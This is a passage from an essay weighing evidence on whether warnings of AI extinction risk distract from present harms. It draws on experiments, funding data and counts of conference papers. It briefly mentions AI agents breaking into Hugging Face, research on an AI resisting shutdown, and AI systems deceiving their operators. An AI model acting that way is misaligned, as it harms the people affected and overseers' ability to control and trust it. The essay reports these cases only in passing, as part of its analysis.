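The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on everyday harms.

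Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry followed. That is plausible, but neither they nor Nature's editors tested their explanations, and both could be partly true. Their claim that more investment need not mean less work on present harms is stronger, since some of the money could pay for that work.

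Executives are prominent in the debate, though academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement too. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. They conclude that executives get their influence from money and position, with or without talk of extinction. This is a good reply to the claim that doomsday talk created that influence, but a weaker one to Kak, who complained that such warnings make the industry's own people look like the natural experts on what to do next.

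Their evidence about companies' framing is thinner. They note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased images produced by the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024, and that Google took the feature offline. This shows that bad publicity can force a company to deal with a present harm, but it doesn't show what the company's lobbyists tell legislators. They also argue that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people ask for more of it. The investor Marc Andreessen had a similar worry in 2023. Meyer reports that he warned the rules demanded by people who fear extinction could create a cartel of government-approved AI companies. Andreessen and Nature's editors both thought talk of extinction served big companies, but he expected it to bring regulation and they expected it to weaken the case for regulation.

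Swoboda and colleagues use California as their example for legislation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. This is closer to the reverse worry than to the distraction hypothesis, because concern about smaller models served as an argument against a catastrophe bill, although the commercial objection may have counted for more. The vetoed bill may still have taken time from other AI legislation, but nobody in this debate has measured how much time legislators spent on each subject.

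Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because more attention to one subject doesn't always mean less for another. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer who worries about bias might put effort into cleaning the training data, while one who worries about extinction might think that effort ineffective. They conclude that the hypothesis is "largely unsupported". This is fair to critics who stated it as fact, but most of the analysis shows only that the critics haven't proved their case, and someone would have to measure distraction to show that it doesn't happen.

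### What people worry about after reading the headlines

Public concern is the easiest of the four to test by experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

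Each experiment randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

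The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right about public opinion, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of the immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (adjusted P under 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted P = 0.22) |
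| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted P = 0.67) |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05 by luck alone.

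Only one figure in the table supports the distraction hypothesis, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, and it just misses the cutoff after adjustment. The fall did not recur in Study 3. The published numbers imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points in Study 3, so its results are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 but not with one of 0.4. Study 3 was also larger and had a better measure, because each person rated every statement, while people in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. But half of the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so Study 3 would have missed an effect of the headlines that occurred only in Britain.

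In Study 3, people in every group rated AI as less capable of causing existential catastrophe than immediate harms, and rated catastrophe as less likely, so if either risk has trouble attracting public concern, it is catastrophe. Meyer reported that in 2023 polls, a vast majority of Americans saw AI as an existential threat. These results are compatible because a person can take a threat seriously when a pollster asks about it and still worry more about her job.

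Oddly, people rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if it happened, about as high as the impact of immediate harms. Taken literally, that would make human extinction about as significant as biased algorithms. People may have been imagining something much milder, or giving high ratings to anything that sounded bad. Either way, the impact scale seems to be a crude measure, and it produced the only result suggesting that concern about one risk distracts from the other.

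A more basic limit of the experiments is that a person can rate every harm on the list ten out of ten, while a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. The first two studies did include rankings, which force a choice, but the published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings. People also answered after seeing a single set of headlines, and years of coverage might affect them differently. Hoes herself says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

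The researchers also did not ask about cognitive harm. They asked about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss, which newspapers had covered for years. Loss of skill is less familiar, so people may have weaker opinions about it and be easier to distract from it. It is equally possible that reading about AI catastrophe makes people warier of AI in general, including of letting it write their essays. In Study 1, people who read about existential risk also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, which hints at the second possibility, but this effect was smaller in Study 3 and no longer statistically significant.

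Even so, the paper won support from Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and is skeptical of extinction forecasts. After the paper appeared, he said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished two versions of the argument, one about individual opinions and one about the coalitions that lobby governments. The experiments address only the first, but he thought events had counted against the second too, since safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work without wanting to cooperate.

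### Grants, searches and laws

The usual evidence on money and legislation is an analysis Grunewald made in late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite. Grunewald works in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. The analysis used several kinds of data because none was convincing alone.

The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group concerned with present harms, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work of this kind. So funding continued in the months after the extinction statement. But foundations take months to decide on grants, and funding for all kinds of AI work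 may have been growing. The fears of critics such as Buolamwini could still be justified if funding would otherwise have risen more.

Grunewald also compared Google searches. A typical rise in searches about existential risk was associated with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly fewer about copyright. Most other topics showed no clear relation. The estimate for "AI ethics" was negative but tiny, and Grunewald does not mention it in the summary. All these estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unlikely.

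President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The British government's AI Safety Summit is better evidence that extreme risks distract from other harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms. Grunewald accepts this, comparing it to a climate summit that leaves litter to local councils. The comparison works if those existing processes are dealing with the other harms.

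The International AI Safety Report has since dropped bias and privacy from its 2026 edition, a move in the direction the critics feared. The United Nations panel has a wider remit and may make up for this, so it is hard to say whether overall attention fell.

Grunewald's data end in 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi finished collecting theirs in June 2024, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People who read catastrophe headlines in 2024 mostly read about things that might happen, but someone reading about the break-in finds present harm to real victims and a warning about loss of control in the same article. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment relied on keeping those two kinds of headline apart. Repeating it now would show whether people still separate AI's dangers in the same way, and whether a real incident draws more attention away from other worries than a forecast did.

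### What AI researchers publish

Research is a natural place to look for one concern drawing attention from the other, because researchers' time and conference slots are limited. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2022 to 2025. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers. More than 2,000 were about AI safety in a broad sense, up from about 600 in 2022. Ten concerned cognitive and mental health, and the search found no papers on deskilling.

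Ten papers in 18,000 is clearly neglect, but the figures for other safety topics don't fit the idea that work on catastrophe pushed out work on cognitive harm. The two largest groups of papers were about false information and about discrimination and hate speech. Misuse, which includes weapons and cyberattacks but also child abuse material, came third with far fewer. The subjects that dominate safety research at these conferences are mostly the ones that Nature's editors and Whittaker wanted people to work on. To the extent that cognitive harm has lost out to other safety research, it has lost out mainly to research on other everyday harms.

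Safety papers of every kind made up only about 12% of the total, so a researcher could study deskilling without taking a place from someone working on pathogens.

Chalkidis and Søgaard don't blame catastrophe research either. They offer five explanations, which they say rest heavily on their own perception:

- Companies give priority to risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination.
- They also work on problems that put customers off, such as factual errors, and have little commercial reason to help people use their products less.
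- Some harms are easy to see in a single piece of text, while a lost skill is not.
- Researchers under pressure to publish choose problems that already have data and tests.
- Universities follow the industry's agenda, because companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent.

The last of these resembles the editors' complaint that a narrow group decides what counts as a risk. But the industry's agenda, as it appears in these papers, is largely about accuracy and offensive output. The complaint would fit the evidence better if it dropped doomsday and kept the part about industry influence.

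The count doesn't establish how much research addresses catastrophic risk. Chalkidis and Søgaard had no category for loss of control, so papers on whether an AI would resist being shut down were either left out or counted under another category. Their keywords for factuality included "honest" and "truthful", which may have matched papers on AI systems that deceive their operators. Because such deception is a concern about catastrophe, the split between the two kinds of work may be less uneven than it appears.

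The zero for deskilling may also be an undercount, because the published keywords for it were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". A paper about "skill formation", the phrase in the title of Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers, would be missed unless its abstract used one of those keywords. Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many conference papers to check by hand, and they say they wanted the general trend, not precise numbers.

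Much of the best research on cognitive harm, such as the Turkish school trial and the colonoscopy study, appears in general science and medical journals. The engineers who build AI systems could change how an assistant answers a student, but judging by the places where they publish, most of them are not studying what AI does to people's abilities. If Chalkidis and Søgaard's explanations are right, less talk of extinction would not change that, because the five incentives would stay the same.
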